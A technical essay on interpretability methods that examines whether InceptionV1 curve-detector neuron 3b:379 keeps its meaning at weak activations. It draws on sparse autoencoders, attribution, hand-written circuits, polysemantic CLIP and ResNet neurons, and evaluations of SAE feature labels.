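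This trend suggests, though not conclusively, that 3b:359 combines two separate features. A stronger penalty favours the description with the least total activation, which may not be the one the later layers use. Showing that those layers treat the two curves differently would be better evidence.

Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries between objects, most strongly when one side is fur. The autoencoder also appeared to split this neuron into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one, both with the same orientation. A neuron that looks like a detector of one shape can therefore carry a second, related signal. The checks on 3b:379 are meant to find this kind of impurity.

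Gorton describes the study, a 2024 workshop paper, as a very early report that gives examples rather than systematic proof of a trend. Training the autoencoder on only one branch was also riskier than it seemed. When Gorton later trained on all of 3b, even the features most concentrated in the five-by-five branch had about a fifth of their positive weight in other branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the features already found remain valid, but the study may have missed others that are spread across branches.

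Gorton found errors in the Lucent library's port of InceptionV1 by checking it against the original, and submitted a correction. The errors were in a local response normalisation layer, which rescales each neuron according to the activity of nearby channels.

### Do ten neurons cover every orientation?

The OpenAI group's claim that the ten neurons together span all orientations is too strong. The peaks of their tuning curves are spread around the full circle, but some orientations get only weak responses. Double curve detectors make up part of the shortfall, and combinations of neurons make up more. It is more accurate to say that layer 3b as a whole covers all orientations, and that the ten neurons are the most visible part of that coverage.

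If the layer represents a curve in one of the gaps through a combination of neurons, a weak activation in 3b:379 could be that neuron's contribution to the combination. A rater who saw only this activation might attribute it to a poor curve or to noise.

It is also unclear whether the missing detectors can be counted. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) studied how autoencoders handle features with a continuous range of values by training them on an artificial feature shaped like a circle. The autoencoders could slightly lower their training loss by covering the circle with more and more features, perhaps instead of learning rarer ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found a similar arrangement in features such as the days of the week. Each learned feature responded to a limited part of the range, its response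 varied smoothly, and neighbouring features overlapped. The ten curve neurons behave the same way. The number of curve features may therefore depend on the autoencoder's size and settings as well as on InceptionV1.

### One continuous family

*Structuring Sparsity*, which Cammarata co-wrote, replaces the separate detectors with a single feature that has an orientation. Its method, the block-sparse featurizer, gives each feature a small group of directions, called a block, instead of one direction. The length of a block's output shows how strong the feature is, and the output's position inside the block shows which version of the feature is present.

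On artificial data with known features, the method's three variants recovered between 93 and 97 percent of the variance of each feature, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. On InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's output traced a closed loop.

The block could use up to 16 dimensions, although a simple circle needs only two. To find out how it used the others, the study split the loop into harmonics, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per full turn. The table compares the measured shares of variance with those that detectors with identical Gaussian bumps would produce. For a bump of width σ in radians, the share of harmonic k is proportional to e^(−k²σ²); 20 degrees is 0.349 radians.

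| Repeats every | Network's raw response | Recovered block | Calculated for 20-degree bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360° | 43.6% | 58.9% | 43.4% |
| 180° | 25.9% | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| 120° | 16.8% | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| 90° | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |

*Structuring Sparsity* tested whether the higher harmonics were noise by replacing everything but the basic circle with random variation of equal strength. Each higher harmonic then received only about 0.04 percent of the variance, too little for noise to explain them. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun interpret the harmonics as symmetries that the model has learned. They use the second harmonic, which repeats every 180 degrees, to explain why some families of curve-detecting neurons respond equally to a curve and its upside-down version.

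The last column suggests that the ten neurons in 3b may simply have ordinary bell-shaped tuning. Detectors with such tuning would produce nearly the same harmonics as the raw response, without any special sensitivity to half turns or thirds of a turn. The study did not compare the block with this case. The close match also suggests that 20 degrees is a realistic width, though the raw response may not come from curve detectors alone.

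The curve detectors can be described both as a continuous family and as ten separate neurons. The block gives the layer's response to any orientation, including those in the gaps, while the neurons' tuning curves show how that response is divided among the units that feed into the next layer.

### The same plot in a vision transformer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used radial tuning curves to measure the curve features it found. It used features from sparse autoencoders because people found these easier to interpret than the transformer's individual neurons. The test images had a curve drawn in every patch, with different angles and curvatures. For each feature, the study took the highest activation over all patches in an image and then over all images with the same angle.

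Because the plot keeps only the highest activations, it shows which angles can excite a feature, but not how the feature responds to flatter or badly placed curves at those angles. One unusually effective drawing can also lengthen a petal. The curves were much smaller than those 3b prefers. The transformer's patches are 16 pixels wide, and an arc with a radius of 60 pixels strays from a straight line by only half a pixel over that distance. These features may be closer in scale to the small curve detectors in conv2d2 than to the ten in 3b.

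## Tracing weak activations to their causes in the image and the weights

Cammarata proposed using attribution to find out why a particular crop activates 3b:379 weakly. Attribution divides the neuron's activation among the neurons in the layer below according to the weights that connect them. Those weights also show how the network builds a curve detector, and therefore which weak responses to expect.

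### Splitting an activation into its inputs

Layer 3a, directly beneath 3b, has 256 neurons. With a five-by-five filter, 256 × 25 = 6,400 activations in 3a can affect each value of 3b:379. If a(k, i, j) is the activation of neuron k at offset (i, j), and W(k, i, j) is its weight, then

z ≈ b + Σ W(k, i, j) · a(k, i, j)

Each product W · a is the attribution of one input. A positive attribution raised the value of 3b:379 and a negative one lowered it. Researchers disagree about how to attribute the output of a whole network, but there is little disagreement about how to attribute a plain sum.

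The group then turned the 6,400 numbers into a picture. It took the absolute value of each attribution and used feature visualization to generate an image that maximizes

Σ |W(k, i, j) · a(k, i, j)| · a′(k, i, j)

Here a′ stands for the activations that the generated image produces in 3a. The picture mostly reflects inputs that strongly affected 3b:379, and only slightly reflects neurons that fired but have almost no connection to it. The group made the pictures grey and partly transparent so that non-experts could read them more easily.

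The formula has an approximation sign because InceptionV1 does not connect the two layers directly. It first compresses the 256 channels of 3a into 32 mixed channels, applies ReLU to those, and then applies the five-by-five filters. W is the product of the two sets of weights, which ignores the ReLU between them, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge in *Zoom In*. Suppose one of the 32 channels has a value of −3 before ReLU, and its weight to 3b:379 is −2. ReLU sets the value to zero, so the channel contributes nothing, but the formula counts it as +6.

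*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where ignoring such steps hides an influence. Neuron 3b:345 detects boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, whichever side the fine pattern is on. A detector of fine patterns two layers down excites it in some images and inhibits it in others. In the multiplied-out weights the two effects cancel, so the neurons seem unconnected.

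These errors matter most for weak activations, where a small mistake in the sum can change its sign. For any single crop, a researcher can easily avoid them by checking which of the 32 channels fire at each position and leaving out the inactive ones when multiplying the weights. The attributions and an adjusted bias then add up exactly to the pre-activation.

### The curves that the rater missed

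The researchers made attribution pictures for the whole grid of crops. Based on these pictures, they reported that Cammarata had missed subtle curves and suggested that 3b:379 was a "superhuman curve detector" in those cases. They also took the pictures as evidence that the neuron fired because of the curves themselves and not something that accompanies them.

The pictures depend on the neuron's weights as well as on the crop. Suppose a patch of gravel activates every neuron in 3a equally at every position. The attributions are then proportional to the weights, and the picture shows what 3b:379 is most strongly connected to, which is curves. Real crops are less uniform, but a busy texture could be uniform enough to produce a faint arc that is not in the photograph.

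The absolute values add to the ambiguity. The group used them deliberately, to show curves that inhibited the neuron as well as those that excited it, so a curve in the picture might have made the neuron fire less.

One of the group's own experiments suggests that the pictures may add details that are not in the photograph. When the group used attribution to trace curves in photographs, the traces had unwanted short lines at right angles to the edges. Curve detectors respond to such lines, so the optimizer may draw them whether or not they are in the photograph.

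In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found the opposite problem, in which the saliency map depends mostly on the image and hardly on the weights. They made a map by multiplying each pixel of a photograph of a bird by its gradient, a measure of how much a small change to that pixel would affect the output of an Inception v3 network. They then replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, block by block from the top down. The bird's outline was still visible in the map after they had randomized several blocks. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed much the same as in the original map, but when they kept the signs, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

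Adebayo and colleagues' maps traced the output through many layers to the pixels, whereas the curve attributions cross only one step, so their numbers are more trustworthy. The warning about pictures still applies, because an attribution picture might show a faint arc in a crop even if other things in the crop made the neuron fire. Adebayo and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, since viewers easily accept a highlighted shape as the explanation when it matches what they expected.

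Three controls would separate these possibilities.

| Control | Result if a real curve made the neuron fire | Result that would undermine the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Make pictures for "unrelated" crops that left the neuron silent, and have someone look for curves in both sets without knowing which is which | Many more curves in the pictures of firing crops | Equally many in both sets |
| Shuffle the 25 positions of a crop's 3a activations before multiplying them by the weights | The curve breaks up | The curve remains |
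| Blur the faint curve in the photograph, then blur an equally large patch elsewhere instead | Blurring the curve lowers the activation much more | Both lower it about equally |

Blurring gives the most direct answer because it changes the photograph and measures the neuron's response, with no picture to interpret. The other two take less computation to run on hundreds of crops. Passing one of these tests would not prove a picture right in every detail. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes this point about the randomization test, which it treats as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet.

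A researcher could also add up the signed attributions by type of input, which doesn't require recognizing a faint arc in a picture. If early curve and line detectors supplied most of the excitation in the weakly activating crops, that would support purity. If fur or colour detectors supplied most of it in some crops, those crops would be worth examining more closely.

Even then, tracing an activation to a neuron in 3a explains it only as well as we understand that neuron. Gorton examined conv2d1:44, a neuron in the network's second layer that the OpenAI group had been unable to classify. A sparse autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. If some neurons in 3a also combine several features, it would be better to divide the attribution among features than among neurons.

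### How the network builds a curve detector

3b:379 gets most of its input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in 3a. Its filter has a five-by-five grid of weights for each of these neurons. For an early curve detector with an orientation similar to 3b:379's, the positive weights form an arc across the grid, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. The early detector therefore increases 3b:379's input wherever it detects a short piece of curve along the preferred arc. For an early detector with the opposing orientation, the weights along the same arc are negative.

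If an early detector's orientation differs slightly from that of the curve detector it feeds into, its positive weights tend to be larger on the side of the arc where it fits better. The pattern of weights also rotates with the curve detector's preferred orientation, so the ten curve detectors are built in much the same way.

The inputs to 3b:379 help explain why smooth arcs excite it more than lines and angles do. A neuron in 3a has a field of view up to 59 pixels wide, over which an arc with a radius of 60 pixels deviates about 8 pixels from a straight line. An early curve detector can therefore distinguish a curve from a line, and 3b:379 adds up evidence of curvature as well as direction.

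In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues illustrate the circuit with four curve detectors at right angles, chosen for their clean weights and even spacing. They caution that one member of a family may be wired a little differently or have a small exception, so strong evidence about the weights of 3b:379 may not apply to the other nine detectors.

### A toy curve detector

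A much smaller sum shows why weak and negative values are graded. Imagine a neuron with five positions along its preferred arc. Each position adds 1 if it has a piece of curve or line running in the right direction, and subtracts 1 if it has a piece of an opposing curve. The bias is −2. With m matching and o opposing positions,

z = m − o − 2

| Crop | Matching | Opposing | Pre-activation | Activation |
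|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full curve | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Flat curve, which fits only in the middle | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line, which fits at two positions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Opposing curve | 0 | 5 | −7 | 0 |
| Fur, with hairs in several directions | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first five rows follow the order in the grid of photographs, from good curves down to opposing ones. Flat curves and straight lines get lower values because they match fewer positions, so no separate rule is needed for them. In this sense, the group calls weak responses to edges and angles a natural extension of the way the network detects curves.

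The fur gets the same value as the flat curve because its hairs happen to run in the right direction at four positions, even though it has no arc. The toy neuron's weights describe only a curve, so it has no second function, yet it still fires weakly for fur. A researcher would have to know whether weak responses to fur came from the weights along the arc or from other weights before counting them as evidence against purity.

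Accidental matches also explain why misfires should be concentrated among weak activations. Suppose a texture has a 20 percent chance of matching at each position, independently, and never opposes the curve. It produces an activation of 1 in 5.1 percent of crops, 2 in 0.6 percent and 3 in 0.03 percent, so misfires are 160 times as common at the weakest level as at the strongest. The real neuron has thousands of inputs that are far from independent, so the numbers would differ, but many accidental matches at once should still be much rarer than a few.

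### The hand-written detectors

People can easily invent a plausible explanation for a set of weights after seeing them, so the group tested its explanation by writing its own curve detectors without copying the trained weights. Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, present this as one answer to the worry that researchers are fooling themselves. A small Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, about 50,000 parameters in total. Edge detectors fed into simple line detectors, which fed into detectors for lines and early curves, which fed into the full curve detectors.

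The hand-written neurons in *Curve Circuits* responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, which shows that adding up evidence along the tangents is enough to produce the behaviour shown in the heatmaps. This match would have been hard to achieve if the researchers had misunderstood the main part of the circuit.

The comparison with the hand-written network is weaker evidence that the trained neurons respond only to curves. Drawn curves cannot show whether a neuron also responds to fur. Such a response might be found where the two networks differ most, since the hand-written one handles varied colours and textures less well than InceptionV1. InceptionV1 must therefore have machinery for handling texture that the hand-written network lacks. That machinery might only help it find curves on rough surfaces, or it might also make the neurons fire for some textures without curves.

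The hand-written network could help to show whether 3b:379 has a second function. A researcher could run both networks on the same photographs and collect the crops where 3b:379 fires and its hand-written counterpart does not. Many would contain a curve in an unusual colour or texture. If a large group of the other crops shared a feature, responding to that feature would be a candidate for a second function. The shared feature would be much easier to find in these crops than in a random sample of weak activations.

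### Combing

Short lines perpendicular to the curve, on either side of it, slightly strengthen the detector's response, an effect the group calls combing. Combing is easiest to see in the feature visualizations. It also occurs in line detectors and in curve detectors from other networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. There is weak evidence of it in brains too. When a team searched for images that would strongly excite a cell in a macaque's V4, one of the most effective was a round shape with lines sticking out of it.

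The group offers several explanations and does not favour any of them.

- Many curves in the modern world have such lines, including wheels with spokes and clock faces with marks around the rim.
- Combing might let curve detectors help to detect fur in some contexts.
- A perpendicular line contrasts with the curve more than a plain background does, and curve detectors may favour a strong change of orientation around the curve.
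- It may be a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit.

A curve detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a texture of many parallel lines, so lines alongside the curve should inhibit it a little. Direct negative weights would do this, but the inhibition would keep growing as more parallel lines appeared. Instead, the curve detector can receive a small positive input from a neuron that perpendicular lines excite and parallel lines inhibit. Parallel lines can then remove only that small input, because ReLU keeps the neuron's activation from going below zero. As a side effect, real perpendicular lines slightly excite the curve detector.

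The fur explanation matters most for whether the neurons are pure curve detectors, because it would mean they have a second use. The clock explanation could still fit a pure curve detector, since the marks would only make it more sensitive to a common kind of curve.

In the toy neuron, suppose that a perpendicular line adds 0.3 at each of the five positions. By themselves, the lines add 1.5, which leaves the pre-activation at −0.5, so the neuron does not fire. But if they cross a straight line that matches at two positions, as on the edge of a ruler, the neuron's activation reaches 1.5, which is higher than its response to a flat curve. Combing could thus make the neuron fire on some straight edges, even though combing alone could not make it fire.

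An easy way to test whether combing alone activates 3b:379 is to draw an arc with short perpendicular lines, then erase the arc and keep the lines. If the neuron still fires, combing is a separate cause of activation, and a researcher should check how often fur activates the neuron. If the lines have an effect only when an arc or edge is present, combing is better understood as part of how the neuron detects curves.

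### The many small weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues report that they saw no sign of a second cause of firing in the weights, but that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that when researchers examine only the largest weights, nobody knows how much they miss in the small ones, and that polysemantic neurons suggest it could be important.

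Small weights can add up if an image activates many of the inputs they connect to. Suppose that 3b:379 has 50 large weights of 1, and that each of the remaining 6,350 is 0.02 in size. A perfect curve that activates all 50 large-weight inputs at a strength of 1 contributes 50. A texture that fills the window might activate ten neurons in 3a at all 25 positions, also at a strength of 1. If the 250 weights on these inputs are all small and positive, they contribute 5, a tenth as much as the curve. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3 in either direction.

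So a second function could be hidden among the small weights, but it would have to involve many inputs acting together and would probably produce weak activations. A texture is a better candidate than a small object because it repeats across the whole window.

Many of the small weights may have no purpose. At each of the 25 positions, 3b:379 has only 32 adjustable weights, one for each compressed channel. These weights and the compression, which the other 95 neurons in the branch share, determine all 256 weights to 3a. Training therefore cannot set each of the 256 separately, and some are probably by-products of weights that matter. A by-product can still make the neuron fire, though, and later layers might come to depend on it.

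*Visualizing Weights* expressed the hope that networks with few connections would reduce this problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) later applied the idea to language models trained with most of their weights at zero. It shows the complete circuit that one model uses to close a quoted string. Sparse training avoids the tail of small weights in a new model but does not explain the tail in an existing one. The paper also reports preliminary results from linking a sparse model to an ordinary one at every layer so that the sparse model can stand in for the ordinary one.

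The weights make a strong second function in 3b:379 unlikely. A stimulus that excited the neuron as much as a curve does would almost certainly need large weights of its own, and the group found none. The weights also explain why straight edges, angles and flat curves should activate the neuron weakly. The evidence is much less complete for the weakest activations, because textures could act through the small weights and the group relied largely on attribution pictures without controls.

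*Visualizing Weights* suggests breaking down a neuron's gradients over many images into a few recurring patterns. The same method could be applied to the signed attributions of several thousand crops that weakly activate a curve detector. It should give mostly partial arcs if the neuron responds only to curves, and a separate pattern of texture inputs if it does not.

The other experiment is to edit the weights. According to Olah's slides, after the group removed a detector of right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. A researcher could similarly set all the small weights into 3b:379 to zero and run the photographs again. If the neuron still fired on the weakly activating crops without visible curves, the curve-shaped weights would be responsible. If it stopped firing on those crops but still fired on real curves, the small weights would be the cause,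 and the researcher could then examine those crops for a common subject.

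## Neurons whose strong and weak activations mean different things

As the activation of 3b:379 falls, its images change gradually from good curves to flawed ones, and then to images without curves. Researchers have found other neurons whose strongest examples suggest a description that is wrong, or much too narrow, for the rest of the range. These neurons illustrate how 3b:379 could have failed the check.

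### A curve detector that detects cups

Neuron 4a:406, which the OpenAI group considers a detector of tilted circles such as the tops of cups, responds mainly to upward-facing curves when tested with drawn arcs, but also at two other angles. A tilted circle contains several kinds of curve. From an angle e above the horizontal, a round rim of radius a looks like an ellipse with half-width a and half-height b = a · sin(e). The curvature is b/a² at the front and back of the rim and a/b² at its left and right ends. The ends are therefore more tightly curved by a factor of

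(a/b²) / (b/a²) = (a/b)³ = 1 / sin³(e)

At 30 degrees, this factor is 8. A neuron that detects the whole rim could respond partially to a broad arc at one orientation and to tight arcs at two others. The group did not match the extra responses to parts of the rim, but showing 4a:406 complete ellipses would test the idea. If the neuron detects the whole rim, ellipses should excite it much more than any single arc does.

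A neuron with several peaks on its tuning curve is therefore not necessarily polysemantic, because one object may contain all the shapes that produce those peaks. Double curve detectors also have more than one peak, but nobody has found a single object that would explain them.

The group also uses 4a:406 to illustrate how subjective interpretation can be. Layer 4a is partway between representing abstract shapes and representing objects, so researchers have to judge which description suits a neuron better.

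### The Donald Trump neuron

Hand-labelling gave a less tidy result on CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Captions often name public figures, and every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined had a neuron for Donald Trump. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

Cammarata labelled about 650 images, again without seeing their activations. Filling the most extreme activation levels meant checking millions of images.

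More than 90 percent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. At lower activations, the neuron also responds to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. These images show different people, whereas the weak examples of 3b:379 are flawed versions of its strong ones. "Donald Trump" describes the strongest activations well, but the moderate ones need a broader description, such as "Donald Trump and his political circle".

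A broad description is risky because someone looking for associations can find one between almost any two public figures. Goh and colleagues partly addressed this with a second experiment. They searched the web for pictures of various people giving a speech at a microphone, kept those that showed the face clearly, and compared the median activation for each person. Using the same setting for everyone makes it more likely that the differences come from the people themselves. The team found that the activations matched its informal sense of how closely each person was associated with Trump. Having people rank the names before anyone saw the activations would have been a stricter test.

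Unlike the stacked plot, this experiment also shows which activations a given kind of image produces. If photographs of Pence usually left the neuron silent, a reader could easily miss this in the stacked plot, because those photographs would be mixed in with the huge number of images whose activations are near zero.

The negative values were interpretable too. The images that inhibited the neuron most included musicians, video games, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, too few to support a conclusion, so the team took the top ten results of an image search for each subject without looking at their activations. These images reliably produced values between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. Checking a rare category with a targeted search takes much less work than labelling thousands more random images.

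### A change between medium and strong activations

Another CLIP neuron comes closer to meaning different things at different activation levels. It responds most strongly to images related to East Africa, and Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images from across its range. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols. The medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. The team called this a regime change, and it was the clearest they had seen in any neuron they had studied closely.

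The top images are a poor guide to most of the images that excite this neuron. Someone who looked only at the top images might conclude that the neuron detects national symbols, and would then expect weaker activations to come from small, faded or partly hidden flags, much as weaker activations of 3b:379 come from flat or broken curves.

The team suggests that a flag and the ethnicity of the people in a picture are both evidence of where the picture comes from. A flag is rare but strong evidence, while ethnicity is common but weak evidence. Suppose that one image in 1,000 comes from the region, and that the neuron's activation is proportional to the logarithm of how many times more often something appears in those images than in others. The figures below are invented.

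| Content | Share of images from the region | Share of other images | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National flag | 5% | 0.001% | 5,000 | 8.5 |
| Person of African descent | 60% | 6% | 10 | 2.3 |

The flag activates this imaginary neuron almost four times as strongly as images of people of African descent do, but those images are about 1,000 times as common in the dataset. The neuron responds to both groups through the same calculation, even though they look unrelated, and its top examples show only the flag.

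The neuron can therefore have one function, "evidence for this region", even though no visible feature is common to its whole activation range. But a person who relied on the flag description would still not know that the neuron usually responds to ethnicity, which matters a great deal when checking a model for bias.

### Different datasets, different descriptions

Top examples also depend on the collection a researcher searches. In 2021, researchers at Google searched several collections of text for the sentences that most activated neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences from one collection often shared a simple pattern, but those from another collection shared a different one. Each set made the neuron seem to encode a single, simple concept, when it actually encoded something far more complex. The researchers found the same illusion in combinations of neurons.

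They traced it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the texts, since common collections cover only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron adds a score for sport to a score for dates. In a collection of sports reports, nearly every sentence scores highly for sport, so the top examples are the ones that also contain dates. In a history book, nearly every sentence contains dates, so the top examples are the passages about sport. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would miss that the neuron responds to both.

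All the photographs used to test 3b:379 came from ImageNet, where many of its strongest examples are clocks. The drawn curves make it very unlikely that "curve" is an illusion of this kind, but they don't show whether the weakly activating images would look the same in another dataset. A simple test would be to repeat the grid with aerial photographs or medical scans.

### How common such neurons are

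*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) gives a rough idea of how often neurons mix concepts. It used logical formulas such as "water or river" to describe the highest activations of 128 neurons in an image classifier. The researchers inspected the formulas and judged 31 percent of the neurons to be polysemantic.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected another 128 neurons but divided each neuron's activations into five ranges. A neuron passed only if its descriptions were related in all five. By that standard, about 85 percent were polysemantic. Unit 455 in ResNet-18, for example, passes because it responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Unit 368 fails because its ranges correspond to windmills, closets and amusement parks.

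The jump from 31 to 85 percent is only a rough measure of how much people miss by looking only at top examples. The two teams used different formula lengths, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgements were subjective. A neuron also has more chances to fail with five comparisons than with one. The weakest range is a particular problem because 93 percent of the ResNet-18 neurons had generic descriptions there. If every generic description had counted as a failure, at most about 7 percent of neurons could have passed. Since 15 percent did pass, some of those probably had generic descriptions.

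Measures of fit can overstate how well a description matches weak activations. La Rosa and colleagues scored each description by dividing the area where it overlapped with the activations by the total area that either covered. The average score was 0.27 for the weakest range and 0.09 for the strongest. The weakest range scored higher largely because its descriptions covered something in nearly every image. A high score for weak activations may therefore mean only that both the activations and the things described are common.

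### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

Much of the recent evidence concerns features from sparse autoencoders trained on language models. A model usually writes a short label for each feature from texts that activate it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared labels written from the most strongly activating examples with labels written from examples across the whole activation range.

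Another model tested the labels of more than 500 features. For each feature, it read the label and tried to distinguish 100 texts that activated the feature from 100 that did not. Ten of the activating texts came from each tenth of the activation range. All the labels became less accurate at lower activations, but those based on the top examples lost accuracy faster than those based on the whole range. The labels based on the top examples were better at rejecting texts that did not activate the feature. Those based on the whole range covered more of the weak examples, but some were so broad that they gave little information about the feature.

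A poor score could come from a bad label rather than from the feature itself. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoided this problem by not using labels. They showed a judge five texts, four that activated a feature to a similar degree and one that did not activate it, and asked which was the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

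The researchers themselves served as the human judges, and they found the intruder 65 percent of the time across 56 features and 78 percent of the time in the highest deciles. Accuracy fell at lower activations but stayed well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it remained above 75 percent even in the lower deciles. Weak activations of these features evidently share something a judge can recognise, although the test does not show that strong activations share the same thing.

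For that question, Paulo and Belrose used five texts that all activated the feature, but drew the intruder from a different decile than the other four. They used the language model Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| Four texts | Intruder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest decile | Lowest decile | 51% |
| Low decile | High decile | About 13% |
| Chance | | 20% |

The first result rules out the idea that most features simply switch on for one concept, because then the weak example would look like the strong ones. The second result is more surprising, because the judge chose the strong example less than 20 percent of the time. If weak activations had a clear meaning of their own, a strong example among them should look out of place, and the judge should choose it more often than that. The strong example may have been the clearest case of what the weak ones showed faintly, which would resemble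 the gradual decline of 3b:379. But if the four weak texts had little in common, the strong example could also have seemed the least odd of the five. The averages could hide a minority of features whose meaning does change.

The same test would work on 3b:379 with crops instead of texts, but the intruders would need to be checked for activation of the neuron. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran intruder trials on features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The judge found the intruder in 34.3 percent of trials. In 5.8 percent of the 5,640 trials, the target feature was active somewhere in the supposed intruder. One feature had this problem in 22 of its 24 trials, which made it look less interpretable than it may be.

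### Why a single score can hide the problem

A label tested on all inputs may still not fit the weak activations. In the first version of their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well a neuron's activation correlated with the presence of what its label described. They tested five labeling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The best method averaged a correlation of only 0.19, and the others averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. The team suggests that the best method did better because it was the only one designed to describe the whole activation range, while labels based on top examples are often too specific.

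But correlation weights the strongest activations heavily. Suppose again that a neuron fires on 11 percent of crops and that its activations are exponentially distributed with mean s. The table shows how well different labels would correlate with the neuron's activation if each were true of exactly the crops listed.

| Crops the label is true of | Correlation with activation |
|---|---|
| All that make the neuron fire | 0.69 |
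| Only those above s | 0.85 |
| Only those above 2s | 0.78 |
| Only those above 3s | 0.63 |
| Only those above 5s | 0.35 |

A label that fits only the strongest 5 percent of firings, those above 3s, scores almost as well as one that fits every firing. A label that misses all activations below s scores better than either. So weak activations can mean something completely different even when the correlation is high. A label that held only above about 6.7s, or for one firing in 800, would score 0.19, so a very low correlation is consistent with the team's explanation, but many other kinds of error could produce the same score.

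Testing on random inputs can also miss errors in a label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature that fires for both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only about 0.01 percent of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. About 90 percent of random 1,000-token samples would include neither, so they could not reveal that a label mentioning only Socrates was incomplete.

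Another check is to write new inputs, much like drawing curves for 3b:379. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated passages intended to activate each feature. For eight features that had scored above 0.9 for interpretability, none of the passages activated the feature. Three of these failures may have happened because the relevant words came at the very start of the passage. The other five suggest that a label can fit a feature's known examples but poorly predict what will activate it.

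Sampling from the whole range has since become more common. *DECODE* (2026) uses 20 activating examples per feature, sampled from different activation strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the model that writes the labels up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's non-zero activations. It then tests the labels on separate texts, including inactive ones where a similar feature fires. This clearly improves on using top examples alone, but if a fifth of the weakest quarter had a second meaning, five examples would miss it 33 percent of the time.

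### Telling a decline from a change of meaning

These cases differ in what replaces the strongest images as the activation falls.

| Neuron | Images across its range | Description that covers them |
|---|---|---|
| 3b:379 | Good curves, then flat, tilted or broken ones | A curve in one orientation, more or less well formed |
| 4a:406 | Tops of cups and pans; single drawn arcs at three angles | A tilted circle |
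| CLIP's Trump neuron | Trump, then his associates | Trump and things associated with him |
| CLIP's East Africa neuron | National symbols, then people of African descent | Evidence for a region, with no shared visible feature |
| ResNet-18 unit 368 | Windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges | None known |

A peak in the middle of a stacked plot does not by itself show a change of meaning. For 3b:379, the label "imperfect curve" is most common at intermediate activations, where "curve" has become less common. This is a decline rather than a change of meaning because an imperfect curve is a worse version of a good one. A researcher can test for a decline by gradually degrading the stimuli that activate a neuron most strongly and comparing the results with images sampled from lower activations. Flattening or tilting a drawn arc lowers the activation of 3b:379 and produces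 the kind of shape found in photographs that activate it more weakly. Fading a flag might lower the activation of the East Africa neuron, but it would not produce the images of people that dominate that neuron's middle range.

The share of a label at one activation level can also mislead, because some things are common everywhere. It helps to divide that share by the label's share of the whole dataset:

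enrichment(L, k) = r(L, k) / Σ P(j) · r(L, j)

Here r(L, k) is the share of images at level k that have label L, P(j) is the share of the dataset at level j, and the sum covers all levels. By Bayes' rule, an enrichment of 5 means that an image with that label is five times as likely as an average image to produce an activation at that level. For example, if fur appeared in 10 percent of weakly activating crops and 2 percent of all crops, its enrichment would be 5. If it appeared in 10 percent of both, its enrichment would be 1, and a crop with fur would be no more likely than an average crop to activate the neuron weakly.

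Even with an enrichment of 5, fur might excite 3b:379 only because hairs happen to line up along its preferred arc, not because the neuron has a second function. If so, rotating a crop of fur should change the activation sharply, and the crops that still excite the neuron should have hairs running along the arc. If fur excites the neuron about equally at every angle, the curve-shaped weights are probably not responsible.
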